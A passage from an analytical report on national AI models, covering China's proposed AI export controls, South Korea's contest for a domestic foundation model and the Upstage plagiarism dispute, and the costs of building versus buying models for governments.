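Chinese developers supply many of the alternatives to Llama, and their government has begun to regulate what they may send abroad. In July, Reuters reported that officials had discussed limiting foreign access to the most advanced Chinese models with companies including Alibaba and ByteDance. On 16 October China's commerce ministry proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026), a Reuters report, sets out the main points:

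- The controls cover deploying a model abroad if it contains restricted technology.
- They exclude access through websites, apps and programming interfaces.
- Technology that is already public through open releases or papers is exempt.
- Exporters of open-source technology will get simplified licensing.
- Companies had to start registering certain transfers at once, although public consultation on the draft ran until 15 November.

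*DeepSeek and MiniMax cleared to take AI models abroad, state media says* (2026) reports further details from a post by an account affiliated with Chinese state television. According to the post, China would ban the export of models trained on what it classes as "core data" and restrict those trained on "important data", whatever their size. DeepSeek and MiniMax had already registered and obtained the right to release models openly and license them abroad.

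The most valuable part of the draft for builders is the exemption for public technology, which means the draft does not cover the Qwen weights they already hold. The draft also doesn't seem to have stopped new releases. EconoTimes' *China Proposes AI Cyber Export Controls as GLM-5.3 Weights Go Public* (2026) reported that another Chinese model's weights were released within a week of the announcement. But Chinese companies now need a form of state approval for something they used to decide themselves, and the state could refuse it.

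The American order cut off people who used a model as a service, while the Chinese draft covers the transfer of models but not services. A builder who holds a model's weights to guard against American restrictions is therefore exposed to changes in Chinese policy, at least for the next version.

#### New sources of weights

Other companies have also released open-weight models. Mistral released the weights of a trillion-parameter model in late October 2026, according to The Next Web's *Mistral releases open weights for its 1 trillion-parameter Large 4 model*. On 1 December Amazon followed with a model that it presents as an American alternative to the Chinese ones, according to The Rundown AI's *Amazon's Ergo targets fast, cheap AI with open weights* (2026).

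With these releases, open weights seem unlikely to disappear completely, but the new models are only a limited replacement for Llama. A model with a trillion weights at two bytes each needs 2 terabytes of memory, far more than most of these projects have on the machines they use to train and run models. A university working on Basque needs a good base model with 8 to 70 billion weights that has already been trained on some Basque text. Google and Alibaba have been supplying such models. Apertus, with 70 billion weights, is another option, and its developers published the training data too. If Alibaba stopped releasing models, builders would have less choice and would depend much more on Google.

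### South Korea's test of independence

South Korea has had to decide how much of a national model can come from abroad. In 2025 its Ministry of Science and ICT chose five teams, from LG AI Research, SK Telecom, Upstage, Naver Cloud and NC AI, to compete for state support. The aim was to reach 95 per cent of the performance of the world's leading models. The ministry required the teams to design and pretrain their own models rather than adapt foreign ones.

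The Korea Times' *Naver Cloud, NC AI cut from national AI foundation model race* explains the technical, policy and ethical criteria the ministry used to judge independence. The technical criteria required a team to train its model from start to finish with its own architecture, data and methods, though it could use open-source tools. The policy criteria ruled out foreign licences that could restrict Korean control of the model. The ethical criteria required the team to disclose what it used and comply with open-source licences.

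#### Upstage's proof

The first dispute came before the ministry announced any results. On 1 January 2026 Ko Seok-hyun, the head of a Korean startup, claimed that Upstage had derived its Solar Open 100B from GLM-4.5-Air, a Chinese model. His main evidence was a 96.8 per cent similarity between certain weights of the two models, as Asia Business Daily's *Upstage AI Plagiarism Controversy Settled* reports.

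The weights in question belong to LayerNorm, a step that keeps the numbers inside a model within a stable range. Ko used cosine similarity, which treats two lists of weights, a and b, as arrows and measures how nearly they point the same way:

similarity = (a₁b₁ + a₂b₂ + … + aₙbₙ) ÷ (length of a × length of b)

For unrelated lists that vary around zero, the result is close to 0. But LayerNorm weights usually start at 1 and stay positive. For two unrelated lists with the same average and the same standard deviation, the similarity is about

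1 ÷ (1 + (standard deviation ÷ average)²)

If the standard deviation is 18 per cent of the average, this comes to 0.969, so two models with nothing in common could produce Ko's figure.

Upstage's chief executive, Kim Sung-hoon, made the same objection the next day to about 70 people from industry and government and some 2,000 online viewers. According to Digital Today, a Korean news site, he also said that the LayerNorm weights made up only 0.0004 per cent of the model, and that this proved the other 99.9996 per cent was completely different. That doesn't follow, because such a small sample can't show whether the rest of the model is similar or different.

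Kim's other evidence, a comparison of the tokenizers, was better. Solar's tokenizer has about 196,000 tokens and the Chinese one about 150,000, and they share about 80,000. That is 41 per cent of Solar's vocabulary, and Kim said that related tokenizers usually share more than 70 per cent. The shared tokens make up 53 per cent of the smaller Chinese vocabulary, which is still below 70 per cent.

Upstage also showed its training logs and copies of the weights saved during training. These are the most useful evidence, because training from scratch leaves a recognisable trace. A model with random weights gives every token about the same probability, so with 196,000 tokens its first penalty should be about

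−log(1 ÷ 196,000) = 12.2

A model that began with another's trained weights would normally start training at a much lower loss than one trained from scratch. A team could invent a training log, but outsiders who have the saved weights can run them to check whether they produce the recorded losses. Yoo (2026) writes in *South Korea's AI-model plagiarism spat ends fast, leaving hard questions* that the South Korean dispute ended within days with technical verification and a public apology.

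#### Naver's exclusion

On 15 January the ministry announced that it had eliminated two teams, Naver and NC AI. LG scored highest, with 90.2 points against an average of 79.7. On points alone, only NC AI would have failed, according to Asia Business Daily's *Naver's Unexpected Exit in First Evaluation* (2026). The ministry excluded Naver for using the vision encoder from Alibaba's Qwen without retraining it from scratch.

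Naver replied that it had its own encoder and that the borrowed one played a minimal part. The ministry disregarded this reply because Naver had submitted it after the evaluation began. Evaluators had also criticised Upstage and SK Telecom over their use of open-source work, but the ministry treated that as a scoring matter, not grounds for exclusion. It promised clearer criteria for the next round. Naver accepted the decision and did not apply again.

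#### The August round

The startup Motif Technologies took the vacant place. In August, Lee (2026) reported in *LG AI Research, SK Telecom, Upstage survive next cut* that the ministry had eliminated Motif and kept the other three. Motif's model had scored 47 on an international index of AI performance, which put it tenth in the world and first outside the United States and China. The ministry said the model had done less well on usability and practical application.

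Only 4 points separated the best and worst teams on benchmarks, 2.4 in the expert assessment and 5 in the user assessment, out of a total of 100 across the three categories. A different team came first in each. The ministry praised SK Telecom for large-scale commercial use, and Upstage for integrating its model into a Korean web portal and working with FuriosaAI, a domestic chip designer.

For the next round, the ministry is raising its support from 768 Nvidia B200 processors to about 1,000. As of August, it had not settled the criteria for that round or decided whether the project would continue afterwards.

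### Whether the from-scratch rule makes sense

Supporters of the rule can point out that a country learns to train models only by training them. If foreign weights become unavailable, a team that has chosen its own training data and rescued a failing run can do so again, unlike one that has only adapted a finished model. Lee Seong-yeop, a professor at Korea University, told Digital Today that models meant for core national infrastructure must not carry a risk of technological dependence. Training from random starting weights also rules out any political bias that a model might inherit from a Chinese base model.

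A strict rule is also easier to apply. If the ministry allowed small borrowings, every team would argue that its own were small. But a team can document its starting weights, as Upstage did.

Lee Kyung-jeon, a professor at Kyung Hee University, thinks the rule uses the wrong criterion. He argues that the right to modify and run a model independently is what matters, and that a team with that right doesn't need to start from scratch. The ministry accepted that no licence restricted Naver's use of the encoder. Alibaba couldn't switch it off, and Naver could keep using it even if Alibaba never released another. Naver's model was about as safe as its rivals from the dangers in the first three rows of the table.

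Excluding Naver also removed an experienced team from the contest over a replaceable part. Naver makes HyperClovaX, which showed one of the clearer benefits of Korean training in the tests by Chae and colleagues. The rule still allowed bigger dependencies on foreign suppliers. A team can start from random weights and train on text that a foreign model wrote. Upstage trained Solar Open 2 for 2 million processor-hours on Nvidia chips, which the ministry itself distributes.

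Critics have a good case that Korea rewarded purity over usefulness in January, when a team with enough points lost its place. In the August round, if anything, the ministry gave usefulness more weight than ability. It dropped the team with the best result on the international index because others had put their models to wider use.

Whether the rule was right depends on why Korea is funding the teams. The rule is defensible as a way to train engineers who could build the next model, although Naver could have shown its skill by replacing the encoder before the next round. It was stricter than necessary as protection against losing access to foreign components. The ministry would have done better to ask each team to list those components and how long each would take to replace.

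### Sovereign in name only

A national model that starts from Llama and runs on Nvidia chips in an American company's cloud hardly seems sovereign, and this objection applies to nearly every project in this field. Much of the evidence supports it. In the CNAS index, more than three-fifths of the infrastructure and model projects disclose a foreign partner, and four-fifths of those have an American partner. CNAS says that governments which build data centres to escape American cloud companies still depend on American equipment. It doesn't expect any computing project outside China to become wholly independent of American technology in the near term.

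Defenders reply that the aim is to have a choice of suppliers, not self-sufficiency, which would be a useless standard because even the United States relies on chips and chipmaking equipment produced abroad. According to Stanford FSI, countries are likely to combine guaranteed access to foreign models with some domestic capacity in case that access fails. The domestic model then only has to be good enough for essential work, even if GPT or Claude is better. Having one may also make a cut-off less likely, because a threat to withdraw a service is less effective against a country that can manage without it.

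Being able to choose among base models reduces dependence only where a government can actually switch. AI Singapore has published models built on American, Chinese and Swiss bases, so it could lose any one supplier and continue. The Canton of Ticino can keep translating its confidential documents with Apertus regardless of US policy. Kazakhstan would find it much harder to replace a closed Chinese base. Stanford FSI also warns that many national plans lack clear funding and technical expertise, and a government can't switch to a planned model until it has been built.

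Builders have the least choice over chips, because there are few alternatives to American designs. But depending on foreign chips takes longer to cause harm than depending on a foreign service. American controls have kept the most advanced chips from Chinese companies, and AsiaOne reports that this has helped keep Anthropic and OpenAI ahead, but the Chinese companies have still trained models that much of the world now downloads. Most other countries have neither China's engineers nor its money, so the same controls would probably harm them more.

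The word "sovereign" describes a model's origin, not what would happen if a supplier withdrew. A ministry that uses ChatGPT for daily work and keeps a tested open-weight model on its own machines may be safer than one that relies on a national model hosted only in an American cloud.

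## Cost, use and the alternatives to building a model

A ministry with a tested model on its own machines can keep using it if it loses access to a foreign service, but someone has to pay for the machines, the staff and the next version. Florez, who led LatamGPT's pretraining, puts the cost of continuing to train its Llama base at about $360,000. Running a model of that size could cost nearly as much every year. An administration that needs fewer than about 25 million answers a year would probably pay less to get them from a general model. Many of the benefits that builders promise require only data, tests or skilled people, without a new model.

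### Five ways to spend the money

| Choice | What the money buys | What remains if the money stops |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Train from scratch | A great deal of computing and text, and experienced engineers | A model of known origin, and people who can train another |
| Adapt an open-weight model | Less computing, local text and tuning examples | An ageing model, the text and some trained people |
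| Buy a localised service | Answers, and a foreign developer's help with the language | Little, unless the contract says who keeps the data |
| Join a regional project | A share of the computing and staff | A shared model and contacts abroad |
| Pay for datasets and tests | Texts, recordings, translators and reviewers | Material that every developer can use |

A government can combine these. It might buy a service for office work, for example, and pay for speech recordings in a minority language.

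OpenAI is one of the main sellers of localised services. *The Commercial Landscape of AI Sovereignty Offerings* (Meinhardt, Pava and colleagues, 2026) counted 18 initiatives in the OpenAI for Countries programme in June 2026. About half involve data centres, and six are only about education. Customers get OpenAI's models adapted to their language and needs, but they can't inspect or change the underlying system. Governments short of money may be able to offer data instead, as Iceland did in return for help preserving Icelandic. The supplier can also withdraw, and OpenAI has shelved a planned data centre project in Britain.

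The American government now markets AI exports as a form of independence. In *AI Sovereignty Makes Everyone Weaker*, Omaar (2025) quotes a White House adviser telling Asian and Pacific governments that American export packages would give them the "AI sovereignty" they demand.

### A framework for governments

Lu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Buy versus Build an LLM*, offer governments a method for choosing. Several of them helped to build SEA-LION or Apertus, so they know the work at first hand but also have reason to think well of it. They recommend comparing the options on seven criteria:

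- **Sovereignty:** who sets the limits on answers, and whether the service would survive a crisis or a supplier's withdrawal.
- **Privacy, safety and security:** where the data go and who can read the logs.
- **Cost:** spending at the start, spending every year, and the cost of switching later.
- **Economic development:** whether the project creates skilled jobs and supports local companies.
- **Resources:** whether the country has the engineers, chips and electricity, and what the emissions would be.
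- **National fit:** how well the model handles local languages, customs and law.
- **Timing:** how quickly prices fall and models improve.

The costs of building a model go well beyond training. Builders pay for machines, data and recruitment at the start, then for electricity, maintenance, salaries and trial runs. They may earn some of this back by charging companies for access. Buyers pay little at first, but their bill grows with use, and the supplier can raise its prices once a department relies on the service.

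On the timing criterion, a country has a reason to wait because training gets cheaper every year. But a country that waits doesn't gain experience, and Lu and colleagues call the resulting disadvantage "capability debt". They suggest making small early investments, such as pilot training runs and national tests, and deciding again whenever prices, laws or open models change significantly.

They conclude that no single approach suits every country and that most will combine several. Neither Singapore nor Switzerland requires its national model for every purpose. For governments with little money or expertise, they consider tuning an existing open model more practical than pretraining a new one.

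This advice is sensible, but the framework doesn't weight its criteria, so two ministries could apply it to the same facts and reach opposite decisions. It also assumes some benefits of ownership. Lu and colleagues write that owning a model lets an institution keep the model's values consistent with local culture, but the tests of national models provide little evidence of this. Stanford FSI suggests a more practical distinction, between uses for which a "good enough" model will do and uses that need a frontier model.

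### What projects have spent

A published training cost is often just the processor-hours of the final run multiplied by a market price. *Olmo 3* (2025) gives a cost of $2.75 million for an American fully open model with 32 billion weights, calculated this way at $2 per processor-hour. The developers warn that such figures leave out a good deal, and also report how many days training took. For example, after the first release they ran one stage for another 21 days on 224 processors to improve the model. Lu and colleagues cite an estimate by Epoch AI, a research group, that developing a model takes 1.2 to 4 times the computing of its final run.

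The budgets below cover anything from one successful series of training runs to a whole national programme. *A Sovereign, Indic-First, Reasoning Model* (2026) and *EngGPT2* (2026), which describes an Italian model, give processor-hours for each stage. The Korean figures come from *Korea’s Trillion-Dollar Sovereign AI Investment* (Kan, Wang and Patel, 2026). The Korean government dropped the maker of Motif 3 from its contest in August.

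| Project | Amount | What it covers |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Indian reasoning model, adapted | About $106,000 (53,000 processor-hours) | Computing for the released model |
| SEA-LION version 3, 70 billion weights, adapted | About $152,000 (76,000 processor-hours) | Computing for training |
| EngGPT2, from scratch | €500,000 (250,000 processor-hours) | Computing for training |
| LatamGPT, adapted | $550,000 | Reported funding of the project |
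| Motif 3, from scratch | About $15 million | All computing, including experiments |
| GPT-NL, from scratch | €13.5 million | Starting budget of the project |
| South Korea's national programme | About $350 million | Total government budget |

The first two dollar amounts are both calculated at $2 an hour. The Indian figure excludes tests, discarded runs, repeated attempts and the computing needed to translate training material, so the actual cost was higher.

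Data can cost more than computing. In the first round of its contest, South Korea spent about $45 million on data, three times the computing bill for Motif 3. Most of that money went to Korean companies for books, news articles and broadcasts. Some of the material SEA-LION's builders needed, such as accounts of rural farming and migrant workers' lives, wasn't online, so they had to collect it through interviews. Lawsuits against AI companies had also led owners of copyrighted text to expect higher prices.

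Figures for staff costs are the hardest to find. South Korea offered each team about $1.4 million to recruit researchers from abroad, and only Upstage accepted. Lu and colleagues suggest judging the budget for a model by the market value of companies that can build a similar one. That would be billions of dollars for the best-known developers, but their market value also reflects expected profits. Motif, by contrast, has fewer than 30 people and had raised only $17 million. Kan and colleagues conclude that any major country could afford to train a good model from scratch, but a Basque project would run out of text before it ran out of money.

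#### Where LatamGPT's $550,000 comes from

The figure dates from the launch on 10 February 2026. AFP's *Latam-GPT* (2026), published that day, says the money came mainly from CAF, a Latin American development bank, and from CENIA itself. Euronews (2026) repeated the sum two days later. Its description of the funding closely matches the launch-day text from Marca Chile (2026), a Chilean promotional site, so both probably rely on the same announcement.

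Neither AFP nor Euronews breaks down the sum. *LatamGPT Navigates the Gap Between Regional Aspiration and Market Realities* (Rivero, 2026) attributes about $300,000 to CENIA and $250,000 to CAF. The total of about $550,000 is therefore what the two institutions contributed, which may differ from what the model cost.

Florez estimates that training from scratch on 2 trillion tokens would cost $1.2 million, and that continued pretraining on 300 billion tokens would cost $360,000. Florez gives a running time of six days on 128 processors for the continued pretraining. That is about 18,400 processor-hours, at nearly $20 per hour. At the speed of the Apertus run, the same work would take about 120,000 processor-hours, at a more believable $3 per hour, so the dollar estimate is probably more accurate than the running time.

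If so, $190,000 remained for everything else, including failed trials. Florez also reports that accuracy on the academic exam MMLU fell from 73 to 63 per cent, and the team compared several learning rates to limit such losses. Staff can't have cost the project much either. *Latam GPT* (2025), a set of project slides, lists 130 people from more than 50 institutions, and the entire $550,000 divided among them would be about $4,200 each. Their universities and other employers presumably paid most of their salaries. A region that had to hire its own team would need far more money.

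The sum doesn't seem to include the supercomputer that the University of Tarapacá in northern Chile acquired for later versions. Euronews puts its cost at nearly $5 million and Rivero at $10 million. Upkeep is also becoming expensive. Under an October agreement, Microsoft is contributing $250,000 in cloud credits to use by February 2027, according to TeleSemana. That amount, for about four months of computing and operation, is nearly half the original budget.

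### Running a model or buying answers

Lu and colleagues say that heavy use can make a bought service more expensive than an in-house one, but they don't calculate how much use that would take. We can estimate it roughly for a model with 70 billion weights. The weights take up 140 gigabytes, so they fit on a machine with four 80-gigabyte processors and leave room for many conversations at once. The price of a processor-hour in the table comes from *Olmo 3*, and all the other figures are assumptions.

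| Item | Assumption |
| --- | --- |
| Machines | Two, each with four processors |
| Processors | $2 an hour each, all year |
| Staff | Two people at $80,000 a year each |
| Average request | The model reads 1,500 tokens and writes 500 |
| Price of the general model | $3 per million tokens read, $15 per million written |
| Speed of the in-house model | Four answers a second from each machine |
| Hours of use | 2,000 office hours a year |

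The in-house model then costs

8 × 8,760 hours × $2 + 2 × $80,000 = $300,160 a year

and an answer from the general model costs

(1,500 × $3 + 500 × $15) ÷ 1,000,000 = $0.012

The two options cost the same at

$300,160 ÷ $0.012 = about 25 million answers a year

That is 100,000 answers per working day, or five for each of 20,000 officials. It would use a little under half of the two machines' capacity during office hours. A large ministry could reach this volume, but a small municipality couldn't.

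The result depends most on the price of the general model. If a model at a fifth of the price is good enough, each bought answer costs 0.24 cents. With the in-house machines running at half capacity in office hours, the processors alone would cost about 0.5 cents an answer, so the in-house model would never break even. Its cost per answer would fall if the administration also used it at night, for instance to translate archives.

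If the administration spends another $360,000 on training every two years to keep the model current, its yearly cost rises by $180,000 and the break-even point rises to 40 million answers.

The language also affects the price of bought answers, because companies charge by the token. If the general model needs twice as many tokens for the local language as the table assumes, each bought answer costs twice as much, and the in-house model breaks even at 12.5 million answers a year. This holds only if the in-house model has a better tokenizer, because one that splits words just as badly would make its machines take longer to produce each answer.

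These calculations don't account for quality, which may favour the general model. They also don't apply to an office that must keep its text in the building. Such an office could roughly halve the number of processors it needs by choosing an existing open-weight model with about 30 billion weights.

### Who uses the models

There is little public evidence of lasting use. Downloads are a poor measure because an automated test may download a model many times, while a single download can serve a whole ministry. Named users are better evidence, and there are a few, such as the Canton of Ticino with its translator. In February the Chilean company Digevo told AFP that it planned to use LatamGPT to build customer service programs for airlines and shops. In October, TeleSemana still described LatamGPT as a base for later services, with case studies in education, health and public administration to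 come.

SEA-LION's builders cut the main model from 70 billion weights to 27 billion in version 4 because organisations in Southeast Asia found large models too expensive to run. Partners in Thailand and Indonesia helped with the data and training, and developers in the region have made their own versions of the model. But Singapore's public bodies also buy AI. SkillsFuture Singapore, the government's adult training agency, analyses 30,000 customer cases a quarter with a purchased model that searches a private database.

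National models have to compete with services that people already use. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had 88 per cent of the market for model access sold to businesses in 2025, according to a survey that Lu and colleagues cite, published by Menlo Ventures, an investor in Anthropic. Commercial developers replace their models after a few months to about a year, so a national model that is not updated can lose even its existing users.

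New York City spent more than $600,000 on a chatbot that gave unreliable legal advice, then shut it down. Lu and colleagues present this as a risk of building a model, but the city had used Microsoft's AI service, so the case better illustrates the risk of launching any chatbot without enough testing. Other projects never properly begin. National AI strategies in Latin America often have no budget, which a regional index describes as "mucho plan y poca acción" (much planning and little action), according to the Inter-American Development Bank's guide *Modelo de referencia para politicas de IA en el sector publico*.

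### Who repairs faults and answers for harm

A company that sells access to a model as a service can correct a fault once for all its customers, but the developer of an open-weight model can only publish a corrected version and hope that everyone installs it. Some operators may not hear of the new version, and others will have adapted the old weights and would have to repeat that work.

The licence for an open-weight model usually gives operators no help if the model is faulty. Apache 2.0, for example, provides a model "as is" and excludes most claims against its developer. Companies that sell closed services also limit their liability, but a government can negotiate a contract with them that sets deadlines for repairs.

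Someone who gets bad advice will normally turn to the organisation that offered it. In 2024 a tribunal in British Columbia ordered Air Canada to compensate a passenger whom its chatbot had misinformed about fares, and rejected the airline's argument that it wasn't responsible for what the chatbot wrote. The EU's new product liability directive, which covers products that come onto the market after 9 December 2026, counts software as a product. It exempts free and open-source software supplied outside a commercial activity, but a manufacturer that builds such software into a commercial product can still be liable for defects.

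A ministry that runs a university's free model may have nobody to share the cost of a mistake. Before launch, it should decide who receives reports of errors and who has the authority to switch the service off. It also needs money to repeat its tests after every change to the model.

### Whether the money is well spent

Some critics think pursuing national AI at all is harmful. In *The Dangers of AI Sovereignty*, Frazier (2025) argues that if each country insists on its own chips, data, energy and experts, research will fragment and progress will slow. Frazier also expects governments to justify the expense on national security grounds, so that military projects take money and engineers away from health care, education and open-source software. Frazier would rather have governments put a fixed share of their military AI budgets, such as 5 per cent, into endowments for public-interest AI,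 with contributions from companies and charities.

This is a strong argument against trying to control everything, but few small-language projects do that. Frazier approves of open models such as Llama because they let people serve local needs cheaply. A Basque model built on Llama is one example. Frazier also accepts that poor performance in Arabic, Thai or Punjabi gives countries a reason to collect their own data.

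The criticism that these projects duplicate each other's work applies more directly. Dozens of governments are paying teams to clean web text, write tuning examples and repair the same kinds of forgetting. The resulting models may not stay useful for long. Rivero points out that a large company could adapt its own model to Latin America at little extra cost, and LatamGPT already trails newer general models on most tests. Alejandro Barros of the University of Chile told AFP that LatamGPT, with its tiny budget, had "no chance" of competing with the major models.

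Defenders of building a model can accept all this and still favour it for the expertise people gain. Singapore started SEA-LION in late 2022 mainly to acquire expertise, and its first models, with 3 and 7 billion parameters, were a trial. The team then decided that pretraining from scratch was no longer practical for it and turned to adapting open models. It might have made the same choice without the trial, but by then it knew from experience what the work involved. Rivero likewise sees LatamGPT's main value in the hundreds of people it trained and the research networks it created in 15 countries, and contrasts this with a region that only consumes foreign AI.

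CENIA's director, Álvaro Soto, has compared Latin American academics without their own model to people who want to study magnetic resonance imaging but have no scanner. The comparison was fair when most good models were closed. Today these academics can study Apertus or Olmo, including the training data, so the comparison supports buying computing time more than building another model.

A working national model may also help a government negotiate. Good data may help too, as Iceland's agreement with OpenAI shows. But Stanford FSI warns that a country may be able to use such leverage only once, because suppliers will then look for alternatives. A community that publishes its texts for everyone also can't sell exclusive access to them.

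### Which benefits need a new model

| Benefit | What it takes |
| --- | --- |
| Confidential use | Any good open-weight model and a machine to run it |
| Current local facts and laws | A well-kept document collection and a search program |
| A fair choice between suppliers | Tests that speakers have written and checked |
| Engineers who can adapt models | Practice on small models |
| Engineers who can run large training projects | At least one such project |
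| Good writing in a language that general models write badly | Text and examples, and a developer willing to train on them |
| Control over the training data | Training from scratch, or a base with inspectable data |

A community may need to train a substantial model only in the cases in the last three rows, and in one of those a general developer could do the work. Catalonia gives away its datasets in the hope that general developers will do so, which is reasonable for a language of its size. A community of 50,000 speakers can't count on this, and may have to adapt a model itself or ask a regional project to do it.

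Tests are useful whichever option a government chooses. SEA-LION's builders had to create their own because there were no good ones for Lao or Khmer. A ministry can now use the same tests to check whether a bought service is good enough.

Funders can pay for skills and data without building a model. In July 2025, the Inter-American Development Bank approved $650,000 for AI in Latin America and the Caribbean, slightly more than LatamGPT's reported funding. The bank's *Supporting the Advancement of AI in Latin America and the Caribbean* (2025) allocates the money to governance, data and infrastructure, and training people.

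Sharing the work between countries reduces duplication, but it requires governments to keep funding it after elections. Rivero recalls a fibre-optic network that the South American union UNASUR announced in 2009 to make the region less dependent on internet routes through the United States. The members disagreed, money ran short, and the network was still unbuilt when the union collapsed in 2019. According to Stanford FSI, middle-sized countries could also combine their buying power if they agreed on common standards, though agreement would be difficult and the United States might try to strike separate deals with them.
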